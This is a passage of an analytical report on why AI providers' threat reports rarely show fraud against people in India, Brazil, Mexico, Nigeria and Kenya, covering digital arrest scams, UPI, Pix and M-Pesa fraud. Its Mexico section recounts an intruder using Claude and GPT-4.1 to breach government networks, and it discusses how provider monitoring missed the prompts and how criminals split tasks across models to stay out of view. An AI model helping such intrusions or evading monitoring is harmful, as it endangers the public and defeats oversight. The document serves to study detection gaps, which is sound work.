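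Public posts probably matter more after a provider has found an operation. The provider can use them to confirm what happened, estimate the reach and show readers evidence other than private chats. A fraud investigator can't get similar evidence without help from a victim, a messaging company or a bank. This could keep some fraud cases out of the reports even when the provider has banned the accounts.

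Providers' interest in politics and state power therefore looks like the biggest of the three influences on what they publish, with outside investigators especially important in Africa. None of the comparisons rules out that AI-assisted political deception is simply more common than AI-assisted fraud in these countries. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because fraud is profitable and a program that can request 15 headlines and three Bengali news stories at a time would need few changes to request fake bank messages.

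## India: "digital arrest" scams and UPI payments

India is a useful place to check what threat reports leave out, because victims there file millions of fraud complaints and the government publishes totals. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) counts 2.8 million reports of digital payment fraud in 2025, with losses of about ₹229 billion (₹1 billion is a little over $10 million). Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published no fraud case that names people in India as the victims. There is little direct evidence of how much of this fraud involves AI, so it is unclear whether the absence of such cases reflects a failure of monitoring.

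### A fake arrest by video call

Indian law has no procedure for arresting someone by video call. The scammer usually starts by phoning the victim and claiming, for example, that customs officers have found drugs in a parcel sent in the victim's name. A second person then takes over, posing as a police officer or other official. Scammers often pretend to be from the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI, the federal police), the narcotics bureau or the Reserve Bank. An MP named these three in the question that the Ministry of Home Affairs answered in *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

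The scammers may already know a lot about the victim. In ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026), an unnamed home ministry official describes scam centres in Southeast Asia where one team collects personal data from social media, Aadhaar (the national ID system) and tax numbers, and another moves the money. The official says the centres also have studios.

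The "officer" switches to a video call and orders the victim to stay on camera and tell nobody, sometimes for days. Most of these calls took place on WhatsApp and Skype, which Microsoft has since closed, according to Security Today's *Govt blocks 83,668 WhatsApp, 3,962 Skype accounts linked to digital arrest*. The "officer" then produces forged papers, such as an arrest warrant or a court order freezing the victim's assets. Finally, he tells the victim to transfer their savings for "verification" and promises to return the money once the investigation is over.

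The money goes into a mule account, which scammers use to receive stolen money and pass it on. Some people rent out their bank accounts, and others are pressured into handing them over. The Patriot's *Delhi loses nearly Rs 1,000 crore to cyber fraud in 2025* describes a digital arrest that cost the victim ₹3 million. Police froze ₹1.1 million and arrested a man in Himachal Pradesh, who admitted providing his account but said he had been coerced. Training slides from 2024 on the website of NCERT, a government education body, describe people using debit cards for rented Indian accounts to withdraw cash in Dubai, Hong Kong and Bangkok.

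### Complaints have fallen, but the counts disagree

The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, compiles complaints from the national cybercrime portal. The table combines ThePrint's figures with those in Prokerala's *SC issues fresh directions to strengthen fight against digital arrest scams* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). The last column is losses divided by complaints.

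| Period | Digital arrest complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹0.9 billion | ₹23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹3.4 billion | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹19.2 billion | ₹155,000 |
| 2025 | 58,249 (Prokerala) or 17,264 (ThePrint) | ₹6.4 billion (ThePrint) | Unclear |
| January–August 2026 | Over 21,900 | Over ₹6.5 billion | ₹295,000 |

ThePrint's figures for 2025 probably cover only part of the year. If they were complete, complaints and losses in the first eight months of 2026 would already exceed the 2025 totals. But *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that the government's latest status report to the Supreme Court records a decline in both. A separate breakdown by ThePrint attributes 9% of the money lost to cyber fraud in 2025 to digital arrests and more than 75% to investment scams. The digital arrest share would be about ₹20 billion,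 three times ThePrint's other figure for those losses.

Complaints may also have stopped falling. Prokerala's figure of 16,377 complaints by the end of June 2026 works out at about 2,730 a month, and Hindustan Times' total implies about 2,760 a month in July and August.

Scammers also seem to be taking more from each victim. The Week's *Karnataka lost Rs 312.5 crore in ‘digital arrest’ scam over three years* (2025) reports that cases in the state of Karnataka fell from 874 in 2024 to 293 in 2025, but losses barely changed, at ₹1.51 billion and ₹1.45 billion. The average loss nearly tripled, to ₹4.9 million. The authorities recovered only 8% of the money lost over three years.

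The Supreme Court opened a case on its own initiative in October 2025 after an elderly couple wrote to it, according to *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026). Scammers had shown the couple forged Supreme Court orders. In December 2025 the court put the CBI in charge of investigating digital arrests and ordered telecoms firms and online platforms to cooperate. *SC asks govt to define digital arrest as standalone offence* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the CBI was handling about 20 major digital fraud cases, each with losses of at least ₹100 million, and state police were handling the rest. The court has since concentrated on banks. In August it gave the Reserve Bank four weeks to write a standard procedure for mule accounts, and on 30 November it told banks to release frozen money within 48 hours of a refund order.

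### From 355 UPI frauds to 1.6 million

UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money between bank accounts within seconds. A user links an account to a phone number in an app such as PhonePe or Google Pay, enters the recipient's number or scans a QR code, and approves the payment with a PIN. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the system, then instructs the payer's bank to debit the payer and the recipient's bank to credit the recipient. UPI had about 555 million users by June 2026, according to News On AIR's *Nearly 55.5 Crore Users Onboarded on UPI as of June* (2026). It carried ₹314 trillion in the financial year that ended in March 2026.

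UPI ties the app to the user's handset and requires a PIN. These checks make it hard to break into someone else's account, but they don't help when a deceived victim enters the PIN. The Reserve Bank calls account takeovers "negligible" and says most fraud now consists of payments victims approve themselves.

Official totals for payment fraud vary enormously because they count different things.

| Source of the count | What it covers | Period | Cases | Amount |
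|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cybercrime portal | Victims' complaints about digital payments | 2025 | 2.8 million | ₹229 billion |
| Reserve Bank data | All digital payment fraud | April 2025–January 2026 | 2.4 million | ₹38 billion |
| Reserve Bank data | UPI fraud only | April 2025–15 March 2026 | 1.6 million | ₹12 billion |
| Banks' fraud returns | UPI fraud committed on the bank itself | April 2025–March 2026 | 355 | ₹0.02 billion |

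The two middle rows come from parliamentary answers reported in Kashmir Life's *Cyber Fraud Losses Hit Rs 13002 Crore* and *UPI Frauds Spike to Rs 3867 Crore, Cases Cross 53 Lakh*. The last comes from another parliamentary answer, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). Since July 2024, banks have used those returns only for fraud against themselves, so the figure of 355 excludes scams in which a customer pays a stranger and is only a small fraction of India's total.

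The portal also recorded almost five times the losses that the Reserve Bank did, although their case counts for 2024 and the financial year 2024–25 were similar (2.4 million and 2.8 million). The Reserve Bank's registry collects reports from banks and card and wallet companies, and should include all payment fraud, according to the Ministry of Finance (2025). Perhaps banks leave out some payments that customers approved, or record only part of a victim's loss.

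UPI probably isn't the main route for the largest digital arrest payments. The average UPI fraud in 2025–26 was about ₹7,500, compared with ₹295,000 for a digital arrest, and the usual limit for a UPI payment between individuals is ₹100,000. Scammers who want millions of rupees can tell the victim to make an ordinary bank transfer instead. The published digital arrest totals don't separate payments by system, so this is an inference from the amounts.

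### Why so little money comes back

A victim can report fraud on the portal or by calling 1930. According to the government's account, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026), the complaint then goes into a system that connects police with banks so that they can trace the money and freeze whatever is still in an account. The victim then applies for a refund through a separate module.

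Banks have become better at freezing stolen money. Outlook Money's *Cyber Fraud Complaints Continue To Rise; Maharashtra Records Highest Losses* reports that they froze ₹29.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or 29% of reported losses. The 1.27 million complaints in those six months were slightly below the half-year average for 2025, despite the headline.

From 2021 to May 2026, victims reported losing ₹644 billion. The authorities froze ₹107 billion, and victims got back ₹3.2 billion, or 0.5% of the reported losses. So victims hadn't received most of the ₹112 billion that the government counts as "saved" in NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud*. The Reserve Bank doesn't keep figures for frozen or refunded money.

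The Reserve Bank has proposed a one-hour delay on payments above ₹10,000 to individuals and small firms, during which the payer could cancel. Payments above that amount account for 45% of reported frauds but 98.5% of the money lost. The Reserve Bank hopes the delay will break the scammer's psychological hold. That seems less likely in a digital arrest, because the fake officer can keep the victim on camera for the whole hour, or tell them to add the recipient to a list of trusted payees, which avoids the delay. Another proposal would require customers aged 70 or over to get a trusted person's approval for payments above ₹50,000. This is better suited to digital arrests because it involves someone the scammer isn't watching.

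### Fraud from India and fraud against Indians

India also has call centres that defraud foreigners, often by posing as Microsoft support staff or US tax officials. The victims complain to the FBI or to their own banks, so their losses don't appear in the Indian totals. The scammers work in English, and American companies have helped Indian police find them. A threat report on such a call centre would add India to a provider's list of countries, but it wouldn't protect anyone in India.

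ThePrint's sources trace many of the digital arrest calls that Indians receive to Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand, and more than 500 people who had worked in Southeast Asian scam centres returned to India last year. The caller may therefore be an Indian trafficking victim whose supervisor speaks Chinese. An AI provider that sorted accounts by location would record a scam run from Cambodia under Cambodia, not India.

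### Evidence of AI use is mostly indirect

Officials talk most about deepfakes. The Reserve Bank lists deepfake impersonation among scammers' tactics but gives no number of cases. PIB, the government's press office, described deepfakes as a growing part of fraud in October 2025, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi warned at the July 2026 hearing that they can be used for cheating and impersonation. These statements are weak evidence that digital arrests involve deepfakes, because none identifies a case in which investigators found that the supposed officer's face or voice was synthetic. A person wearing a police uniform in one of the studios that ThePrint describes would be as effective without a deepfake.

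The evidence for scripts and forged papers is better, though it comes from outside India. The Poipet network in Cambodia impersonated police and forged legal notices, which comes very close to a digital arrest. Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* quotes OpenAI's term for this, "law enforcement impersonation", but OpenAI doesn't say where the victims lived. Gressel and colleagues' interviews suggest that ChatGPT is common in the region's scam centres, where many digital arrest calls originate, so some of the callers very probably use it.

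| Step | Evidence that scammers use AI | What an AI provider might see | Who else could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Indirect, from Cambodian cases | A script or translation | Telecoms firms |
| Video call | Officials mention deepfakes but don't count them | A request for a fake face or voice | WhatsApp |
| Forged papers | Indirect, from the Poipet case | The text or image of a notice | The victim |
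| Payment into a mule account | None published | Victim records, if scammers upload them | Banks and NPCI |
| Onward transfer | None published | Account lists, if scammers upload them | Banks and NPCI |

### Who could spot a digital arrest

A scammer might ask a model to improve the line "Sir, aapke naam par ek parcel customs mein seize hua hai" ("Sir, customs has seized a parcel in your name"). A classifier would have to interpret Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English, which tests of misuse detection have barely covered. Even if it interpreted every word correctly, it could not identify the scam from this line alone, because a delivery company or someone writing one of the government's awareness campaigns against this scam could use the same line.

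A forged notice is easier to recognise because it combines an agency's name, a criminal accusation and a demand for money. But victims will paste in the same document to check whether it is real. An account that produces dozens of notices with different names is much more suspicious than any single notice.

Translations reveal the least. The closest published case is the Urdu–English fraud in OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), though its victims may not have been in South Asia. OpenAI can evidently investigate fraud in Urdu, which is very similar to Hindi in everyday speech, at least with a tip from Meta.

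Other companies see clearer signs of these scams. A telecoms firm can notice one handset using many SIM cards, and the government has had 781,000 SIM cards deactivated to curb cyber fraud. WhatsApp encrypts calls, so it can't see a scammer posing as an officer, but it can spot new accounts that call many strangers. A bank can see a pensioner send their savings to an account that empties within minutes. Banks and payment companies share a register of suspects, which by March 2026 held over 2.7 million mule accounts and had led them to decline transactions worth ₹95 billion, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026).

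India's Cyber Fraud Mitigation Centre brings banks, telecoms firms, payment companies and police together to respond to fraud in real time. The government's list of participants doesn't include AI providers. If OpenAI found a victim list with mule account numbers, the centre could get those accounts frozen. If the centre shared known mule account numbers in return, OpenAI could search for them without relying on how well its classifiers work in Hindi.

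Google is unusual in running both Gemini and Google Pay, one of the two biggest UPI apps. It could in principle connect a suspicious prompt to a suspicious payment, though privacy rules may limit this. Google doesn't appear to have published a case of doing so.

### The scam may not need AI

Digital arrest scams were common before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of that year's 39,925 complaints must have been about scams that didn't use it. Complaints fell by about half in 2025, while AI models became better and cheaper. Public awareness seems to have affected the number of victims more than AI did. Hindi-speaking scammers don't need a model to frighten other Hindi speakers, and they can reuse a successful script thousands of times.

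OpenAI's cases fit this view to some extent. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI found that the operators it banned were mostly adding AI to "existing workflows" instead of building new ones around it. AI may therefore be less important to the fraud's success, but that doesn't mean scammers don't use it, and any use leaves traces. For example, a Hindi-speaking caller may want a notice in Tamil or Kannada, and a Chinese-speaking supervisor may want to know what the caller is saying.

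It does make the absence of published cases harder to interpret. Suppose that 10% of the 2.8 million complaints in 2025 involved AI and that each scam network caused 1,000 complaints, which would mean 280 AI-assisted networks. If providers published 1% of them, as in the invented region A earlier, we would expect 2.8 published cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 6%. At region B's rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be about 76%. Finding no published cases would then be fairly good evidence that India resembles region B rather than region A.

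But if only 1% of complaints involved AI, there would be 28 networks, and even at region A's rate the chance of seeing no cases would be 76%. The absence of Indian cases would then be unsurprising even if providers monitored India as well as anywhere else. The share of Indian fraud that involves AI is therefore the most important missing number, and none of the official totals includes it. Police could start to estimate it by checking a random sample of seized phones and computers for AI accounts.

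### Mobile wallets in Bangladesh and Pakistan

Many people in Bangladesh pay through mobile wallets such as bKash, and many in Pakistan use JazzCash or Easypaisa. Each wallet is tied to a phone number, and local agents exchange the balance for cash. In a typical fraud, a caller poses as the wallet company's staff, warns that the account is about to be blocked and asks for the PIN and a one-time code. The scammer can then open the wallet on another phone and send the money to an agent to cash out.

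Here the scammer makes the payment, whereas in a digital arrest the victim does. That gives the wallet company a better chance of noticing the fraud, because it can see a login from a new phone followed by a transfer. If both accounts are with the same company, it can also trace the money without asking another bank.

Wallet scams in Bengali or Urdu leave an AI provider with less evidence than the scams in India do, because the scammer needs only a few minutes of conversation, with no forged court order or long script. Anthropic found the Bengali fake-news operation partly through its rigid, repeated requests, but a wallet scammer who makes calls from memory sends no requests.

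## Brazil and Mexico: Pix fraud and a government data breach

Weak classifiers could help explain why AI providers appear to have published no fraud cases with victims in India. That explanation works less well for Brazil and Mexico, because classifiers trained on Portuguese and Spanish can do about as well in those languages as in English. But providers also appear to have published no cases of fraud through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. In Mexico, an intruder used Claude for weeks to steal government data, and an outside company, Gambit Security, revealed the breach.

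### Pix and its refund procedure

Pix is a payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in November 2020 and runs. It moves money between accounts within seconds, at any hour. In a banking app, the payer scans a QR code or enters the recipient's "key", which can be a phone number, an email address, a tax number or a random code. The app looks up the key in a central directory and shows the recipient's name, and the payer approves the payment.

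Victims can ask for their money back through the Special Return Mechanism (MED, from its Portuguese initials). It covers fraud, scams and coercion, according to *Pix MED* (Cardoso, 2026). After the victim disputes the payment in the banking app, their bank alerts the recipient's bank, which freezes whatever is left in the account while the two banks examine the claim.

As Araujo (2026) explains in *Golpe do Pix*, victims have 80 days to dispute a payment but should do so at once, because scammers quickly move the money on. A dispute can return all, some or none of the money, depending on whether the banks confirm the fraud and how much they find in the accounts involved.

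Scammers also abuse the refund procedure. In one scheme, a scammer sends a shopkeeper a payment, claims it was a mistake and asks for the money back. After the shopkeeper returns it in a new payment, the scammer disputes the original one as fraud. If the banks accept the claim, the shopkeeper pays a second time. In September 2026 the central bank extended the deadline for contesting such refunds from 30 to 80 days, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026). The new deadline applies to anyone who received a legitimate payment and lost it to a false claim, according to iG's *Nova regra do Pix amplia prazo para contestar golpe* (2026).

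### Fake relatives and infected phones

A common scam starts with a WhatsApp message such as "Hi mum, I've changed my number." The scammer uses a photo of the victim's son or daughter, chats for a few minutes and then asks for help paying an urgent bill, perhaps claiming that the banking app doesn't work on the new phone yet. The scammer provides a Pix key for a mule account. The victim's banking app shows the mule's name, so the scammer says the account belongs to a friend or a supplier. In another version, the scammer takes over a real WhatsApp account and writes to its owner's contacts.

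Scammers impersonate banks in much the same way. They pose as the fraud department, warn the customer about a suspicious payment, and tell them to send a Pix to "cancel" it or to move their savings to a "safe" account.

An AI provider would have little evidence of fraud in either scam. The message "Hi mum, I've changed my number" could be innocent, as could the line about a seized parcel in India's "digital arrest" scams, and a classifier's understanding of Portuguese doesn't change that. As in India, WhatsApp and the banks are better placed to notice the fraud.

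Malware can take the money without anyone having to persuade the victim to pay. On a phone, it may pose as an update and ask for permissions meant for accessibility tools, which let it read the screen and press buttons. When the user starts a Pix payment, the malware covers the screen and changes the recipient or the amount before the user approves. On a computer, it can replace a Pix code the user has copied.

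An AI provider sees even less of this kind of theft. A criminal might use a model while writing the software, but software that reads screens and presses buttons also has legitimate uses, such as helping blind people. The software doesn't need a model to run, so the provider never sees anything about the victims. The bank sees a payment from the customer's usual phone, apparently with the customer's approval.

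### A projected 39 million disputes

Silverguard, a company that runs a help centre for scam victims, projects that Brazilians will dispute nearly 39 million Pix payments in 2026. InfoMoney's *Brasil fechará 2026 com quase 39 milhões de contestações de Pix* (2026) reports that Silverguard analysed 5,000 complaints its centre received between January and June. A national total can't be calculated from those complaints alone, so the projection presumably also uses data from the payment system.

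Brazil has about 213 million people, so this would be one dispute for every five or six of them. India, which has almost seven times as many people, recorded 2.8 million complaints about digital payment fraud in 2025. Brazil's rate per person would be nearly 100 times India's.

Most of that difference probably comes from how the two countries count. A Brazilian can dispute a payment in a banking app, while an Indian has to file a complaint through a national portal or phone line. Someone who makes four payments to the same scammer can file four disputes. Some disputes are false, like those against shopkeepers, and banks reject others. Brazilians also make tens of billions of Pix payments a year, so 39 million disputes would involve well under one payment in a thousand.

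The disputes also contain almost no information about scammers' use of AI. They identify payments and accounts, but not how the scammer wrote a message or built a website. Victims who complain to a help centre can describe the scam in more detail, but they rarely know whether the scammer used a model to help write the messages or website.

### Signs of AI in Brazil

Deepfake adverts are the most visible use of AI in Brazilian fraud. In October 2025, police in the state of Rio Grande do Sul announced four arrests over Instagram adverts that used deepfakes of the model Gisele Bündchen. Police said most victims had lost small amounts and hadn't reported the losses, so Brazil's huge number of disputes probably leaves out many such scams. A text classifier would be of little use against these adverts in any language, because the deception was in the video.

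The evidence for AI-written code is weaker. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacking campaign against Brazil's financial sector. In February 2026 the attackers sent a phishing email with an attachment disguised as a CV, then installed software to control computers remotely. Within two hours they tried nine versions of a tool for relaying their traffic.

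Unit 42 found hundreds of the attackers' scripts on a server the attackers had left publicly accessible. Some had names like "exploit_creative" and "exploit_careful", which Unit 42 took as a sign that a language model had written them. That is plausible, since the names look like variations a model might offer, but human programmers number their versions too. Unit 42 also doesn't name a model or quote any prompts from the Brazilian campaign. The attackers were also breaking into organisations' networks, which is different from tricking people into sending a Pix.

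### The breach in Mexico

The evidence of AI use is much stronger in Mexico, because Gambit recovered the intruder's conversations with Claude. According to Bloomberg's report of 25 February, carried by Claims Journal (2026), the unknown intruder wrote in Spanish and asked Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data.

According to Gambit, the intruder broke into the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry, Monterrey's water utility and the state governments of Jalisco, Michoacán, Tamaulipas and the State of Mexico. That is eight organizations, and Gambit later put the total at nine. The intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details. Gambit didn't believe a foreign government was involved.

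The attacks began in December 2025. Gambit first estimated that they lasted about a month, but in its technical report of 10 April 2026 it concluded that they continued until mid-February, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The later estimate is probably more reliable because Gambit had more time to study the files.

The most widely reported figure is 195 million taxpayer records, which is more than Mexico's population of about 130 million. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, describes them as records of "individuals and entities", which would include companies. The total may also include dead people and duplicate entries. Gambit also reported the theft of 15.5 million vehicle records, with number plates, names and addresses.

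Claude did much of the technical work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. Gambit attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude.

The intruder used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly to analyze the stolen material. A program sent the model data from 305 internal servers, and the model produced 2,597 reports. The intruder then gave these reports to Claude to help plan the next steps.

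Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help investigate the attack on the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connected to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, and identified it as an important target, although the intruder had not asked about such systems. Claude then tried many passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

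### Mexican denials

The electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government also denied a breach and said the attack had affected only federal networks. The tax authority didn't immediately comment to Bloomberg, but SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reports that it denied the breach too.

These denials are weak evidence on their own, because an organisation can lose data without noticing. Check Point Research found that every AI-assisted attack in its digest was discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences.

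Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its findings, so it had an interest in publicity. But Anthropic banned accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, and Dragos examined the files from the water utility. Their findings support Gambit's account of how the intruder used AI and of the attack in Monterrey, but they don't establish how much data the intruder took from each of the other agencies.

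Mexico's anti-corruption ministry opened investigations into whether outsiders broke in or insiders misused their access. The social security institute had blamed an insider for an earlier leak, in September 2025, that affected nearly 20 million pensioners. If some of the records Gambit counted came from an earlier leak, its total would overstate what the intruder stole with Claude's help.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

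Gambit was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found publicly accessible material from several attacks, including the long conversations with Claude that revealed the breach. Anthropic told Bloomberg it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It also said it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included checks that could interrupt misuse.

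OpenAI said it had identified the intruder's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to help, and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for contacting it. The claim that its tools refused is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have been referring only to openly malicious requests, since summarising the contents of a server looks much like ordinary IT work.

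Neither statement makes clear whether the company had flagged the accounts before hearing from Gambit. The number of prompts makes it unlikely that Anthropic's systems simply had bad luck. Suppose each prompt had a 1% chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others. The chance of no alert in 1,088 prompts would be:

*0.99^1,088 ≈ 0.00002*

That is about 1 in 56,000. So either Anthropic's classifiers missed nearly all the prompts for the same reason, or they flagged some of them and nobody stopped the intruder in time. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts early, and the intruder then opened new ones.

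Anthropic had recently caught a similar operation. In November 2025 it reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets around the world. Check Point Research says that only Anthropic's own monitoring detected the campaign. Anthropic could therefore detect this kind of hacking, at least when suspected state hackers were attacking targets in many places. Two cases are too few to tell whether the type of operator or the spread of targets affected detection.

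The bans may not have ended the attacks in Mexico. Unit 42 describes a campaign against a Mexican transport organisation, federal ministries, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers were active in April 2026, and their servers were still running in June. They had obtained a security certificate for one server on 27 February, two days after Bloomberg's report. If they were the same attackers Gambit described, they were rebuilding within days of the publicity. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings as background to this campaign, but its evidence doesn't establish that the same people were behind both.

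These attackers also ran NextChat, an open-source program that connects to several companies' models, on their own server. A provider would still receive any prompts sent to its own model, but not those sent to a competitor's.

### Payment records and recovered conversations

| | Pix fraud in Brazil | Breach in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Bank customers and merchants | Government agencies and a water utility |
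| Language | Portuguese | Spanish |
| Platform | WhatsApp, banking apps | Government networks |
| Payment rail | Pix | None |
| Size | Nearly 39 million disputes projected for 2026 | 150 gigabytes, according to Gambit |
| Evidence of AI use | Deepfake adverts; little on text or code | 1,088 recovered prompts |
| Who noticed | Victims and banks | Gambit |
| AI providers' public response | No known case | Bans confirmed to the press |

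In Brazil, victims usually notice that their money is gone, and a disputed payment leaves a record even if nobody identifies the scammer. But those records don't show how often scammers use AI. In Mexico, the recovered conversations document the use of AI in detail, but the agencies dispute the loss. An estimate of AI misuse would miss the Mexican breach if it relied on payment records, and nearly all Brazilian fraud if it relied on recovered conversations.

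Providers' own reports do include hacking of governments. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, includes the theft of national identity records from a North African government. The detailed public account of the Mexican breach, however, came from Gambit. The published case closest to Pix fraud is a Nigerian investment scam aimed at Latin America, which OpenAI reported without mentioning Pix or naming a Latin American country.

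### How much language can explain

Language explains little of what happened in Mexico. Claude processed the Spanish prompts well enough to refuse or question some of them throughout the campaign, and at one point it described instructions to delete logs and hide the command history as "red flags". Much of the work was also code, as in the Malian surveillance case, so the language of the prompts mattered less. The failure was that these objections did not lead to a ban before the data was taken.

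Informal Brazilian Portuguese could still cause some problems for classifiers. People on WhatsApp write "vc" for "você" ("you") and leave out accents, while tests of classifiers mostly use tidier text. But better detection in Portuguese might make little difference to the number of published cases, as in the earlier invented example of regions A and B.

If language were the main reason for the gap, fraud against Brazilians should appear in the reports more often than fraud against Indians, since Portuguese classifiers have had far more testing than classifiers for Hindi in Latin letters. The reports include neither, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because they contain few fraud cases with a named target anywhere. OpenAI's exposure of the Russian "Dark Clark" campaign in Latin America doesn't help settle the question, since its operators mostly wrote their prompts in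 Russian.

How Brazilian scammers use AI probably matters more. Like Hindi-speaking scammers in India, they can write to their victims without help. When they do use AI, they may use it to make a video or write software, and the text that a provider's classifiers check may contain nothing that looks like fraud.

Criminals can also divide the work between models. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service sold to criminals. It used an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails for operators who didn't speak English, while open-weight models hosted by another company picked out the payment details and wrote the fraudulent replies. If a Brazilian gang bought such a service, OpenAI would see requests to translate business emails into Portuguese.

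## Nigeria and Kenya: romance fraud and mobile money

The only African operation among the OpenAI fraud cases counted earlier is the Nigerian investment scam aimed at Latin America. Yet Sanderson and Shemang (2025) write in *Cybercrime in Africa* that most victims of African scammers are African. AI providers may therefore notice African scammers mainly when they target foreigners. But one case is very little evidence, and it didn't involve romance fraud, the crime against foreigners for which West African gangs are best known.

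### The Nigerian network

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the Nigerian network together with a similar one in Cambodia. The scammers posed as investment firms, with websites, adverts and fake social media accounts for supposed trading experts. The fake experts invited people into private messaging groups and encouraged them to pay into trading platforms that didn't exist. According to OpenAI, the Nigerian scammers also asked ChatGPT to check their draft adverts against a social media platform's public terms of service.

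OpenAI doesn't say what language these users wrote in or how it found them. They may have written their prompts in English, Nigeria's official language, and asked for adverts in Spanish or Portuguese. They wanted help with a distant market and with hiding their location. Someone defrauding other Nigerians would need much less of that help.

Africa Briefing's *Inside West Africa's online romance fraud networks* describes romance fraud by Nigeria's "Yahoo Boys" and Ghana's "Sakawa Boys", who target Western victims and justify it as revenge for colonial injustices. From November 2025 to June 2026, police in 22 countries made 58 arrests in a joint effort against West African gangs such as Black Axe, according to INTERPOL's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* (2026). In Johannesburg, police raided a syndicate that ran romance and investment scams on retirees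 in English-speaking countries. INTERPOL reports that the syndicate assigned "conversion" and "retention" agents to different stages of the scam.

### How mobile money works

Mobile money works like the phone-based wallets in Bangladesh and Pakistan and doesn't require a bank account. In Kenya, the phone company Safaricom runs the biggest service, M-Pesa. To deposit money, a customer gives cash to an agent, often a small shop, which sends the same amount of electronic money from its own M-Pesa balance. To pay someone, the customer enters the recipient's phone number, the amount and a PIN. Both people get a text message confirming the payment, and the recipient can collect cash from another agent.

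M-Pesa uses phone numbers as account numbers and agents instead of bank branches, so it can reach villages that have no bank. Safaricom's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records 37.15 billion transactions in a year, worth KSh 38.29 trillion (about $295 billion, or $8 per transaction).

Because the account is tied to the phone number, scammers try to take over the number. In a SIM swap, they trick or bribe someone into moving the victim's number to a SIM card they control. They then receive the victim's calls and security codes, and can empty the account if they also have the PIN or reset it.

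Scammers also exploit M-Pesa's confirmation texts. In a false reversal request, the scammer sends a fake one, then phones to say the money went to the wrong number and asks for it back. A victim who doesn't check their balance sends their own money. In a version that targets shopkeepers, the customer makes a real payment, leaves with the goods, and then asks Safaricom to reverse the payment as a mistake, much like the Pix refund scheme in Brazil.

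*Alarm as more Kenyans fall victim to online scam, mobile money fraud* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a variation from July 2026. Kamau Kimani tried to hire a courier, but scammers had cloned the company's website. A caller told him to pay and then asked for his M-Pesa confirmation text, which shows the account balance. Kimani deleted the balance before forwarding it. The caller insisted on the full text, then told him to enter a number, the same amount and his password. Kimani checked the number and stopped. It was a till number, which M-Pesa customers use to pay businesses, so following the instructions would have made another payment.

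A model could have helped the scammers copy the website, but they did the persuading by phone.

### Loan apps, investments and blackmail

Other scams in Africa depend more on software and written messages. From December 2025 to January 2026, police in 16 African countries targeted mobile money fraud, fake loan apps and investment scams in Operation Red Card 2.0. The scams' victims were mostly African, according to INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026).

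Fake loan apps offer quick credit without collateral. The scammers then charge borrowers fees, collect their personal data and harass them for repayment. Police in Côte d'Ivoire made 58 arrests over such scams and seized 240 phones and more than 300 SIM cards. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) notes that some unlicensed loan apps were available on the Google Play Store.

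In Kenya, police arrested 27 people over fake investments in well-known global companies. Victims could start with as little as $50. The scammers showed them invented account statements and blocked every attempt to withdraw money.

Africans are also victims of romance fraud. INTERPOL's assessment describes one form in which the scammer starts a relationship on Facebook, moves to WhatsApp for video calls and secretly records explicit images. The scammer then threatens to publish them unless the victim pays through a service such as M-Pesa or MTN Mobile Money. A demand for payment by M-Pesa strongly suggests the victim lives in Kenya or a nearby country.

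### Why INTERPOL's figures can mislead

INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries for its 2026 assessment, and 36 replied. It reports that 97% of those that replied, presumably 35 countries, had mobile money fraud. That percentage doesn't show how many people lost money. The response rate was 94% in West Africa but only 56% in East Africa.

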